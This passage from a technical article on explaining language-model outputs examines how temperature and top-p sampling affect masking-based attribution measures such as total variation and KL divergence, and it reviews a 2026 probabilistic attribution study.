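For the film sentence, mask A swapped the ranks of "studio" and "company", and mask B moved much of the probability to "the" and "and". Lowering the temperature increased the total variation distance for both masks. Top-p sampling can change this distance far more, although the model's weights stay the same.

| Decoding | Mask A | Mask B |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, all tokens | .03 | .44 |
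| T = 0.5, all tokens | .07 | .52 |
| T = 1, top-p of .8 | .04 | .64 |
| T = 1, top-p of .5 | .03 | .48 |
| T = 1, top-p of .25 | 1 | 0 |

With a top-p of .8, the decoder draws from "studio", "company", "firm" and "corporation" before masking, and from "studio", "the", "and" and "set" under mask B. Only "studio" is in both sets, so the distance rises to .64. With a top-p of .25, the decoder keeps a single token, as greedy decoding does, so mask B scores better than mask A.

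Top-p sampling is also a problem for measures that use the probability of a fixed answer. If the original answer begins with "company", which the decoder removes under mask B, the probability ratio is zero regardless of the rest of the answer. The KL is infinite, as it was for a single token, and the estimator from Amini and colleagues doesn't help because it assumes a finite KL.

Decoding settings also affect comparisons between groups of answers. A high temperature makes answers to the same prompt vary more, so detecting the same effect takes more samples. Under greedy decoding, all the answers in a group are normally identical, so even a slight difference in wording between the groups makes every similarity between them lower than every similarity within them. The test result can then be highly significant even though the meaning is the same.

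### The 2026 probabilistic attribution study

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain answers from both greedy and top-p decoding. Their attribution for a prompt token is

score = log [ P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The second probability is the answer's average probability across every token in the vocabulary that could be put in that position, with more weight on tokens that fit the rest of the prompt. This avoids leaving gaps or inserting random words in the prompt, but it takes a lot of computing. A negative score means the answer would be more probable, on average, with another token in that position.

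They followed up one negative score by editing the prompt. Llama-3.2-1B had given a muddled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe. The prompt began with the label "Passage", part of which had a negative score, and the model's preferred replacement suggested "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer.

Shilpika and colleagues computed scores for eight models and seven prompts. They compared their method with five others on six of the models, the largest of which has 1.7 billion parameters. The comparison used keep and removal tests and two related measures, all on a fixed answer, which was the model's single answer under greedy decoding and the most frequent of 500 sampled answers under top-p. They conclude that their method was better than the others or close to them in most cases.

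The study doesn't settle whether the choice of decoder changes which method ranks first. Shilpika and colleagues chart the greedy and top-p results separately but don't compare the two rankings, and seven prompts would provide little evidence for such a comparison. The decoder only selects the answer to explain, and the scores then come from the model's probabilities before any truncation. Any difference in the rankings would therefore come from the methods explaining different answers, not from top-p changing P and Q. Choosing the most frequent answer also removes most of the variation that sampling produces.

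A separate experiment let the answer vary. It replaced each prompt token with its likely alternatives, had the model answer again, and counted how often the model gave exactly the original answer. Replacing high-scoring tokens produced fewer exact matches, which suggests that a score computed on a fixed answer can give some information about what the model would write if the token changed. But exact matching counts even a harmless rewording as a different answer.

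### The model or the deployed system

To measure what the model itself relied on, the evaluator should compare P and Q at a temperature of 1, before top-k or top-p removes any tokens. These distributions depend on the weights and the input, not on sampling settings that an operator can change. To apply the chain rule to whole answers, the evaluator must also sample the answers from the same unaltered distribution.

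To measure how masking a word affects what users see, the evaluator should apply the deployed temperature and truncation to both P and Q, and sample answers with those settings. Total variation is safer than KL here because it stays finite. When the system also includes retrieval, hidden instructions or filters, comparing groups of its actual answers is usually the only way to capture their effects.

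Sampling with top-p and scoring with the model's raw probabilities can be reasonable for a single answer. Shilpika and colleagues' top-p results show which prompt tokens raised the model's probability of the answer users would see most often. But averaging raw KL values over answers drawn with top-p estimates neither the model's divergence nor that of the full system, which includes top-p sampling.
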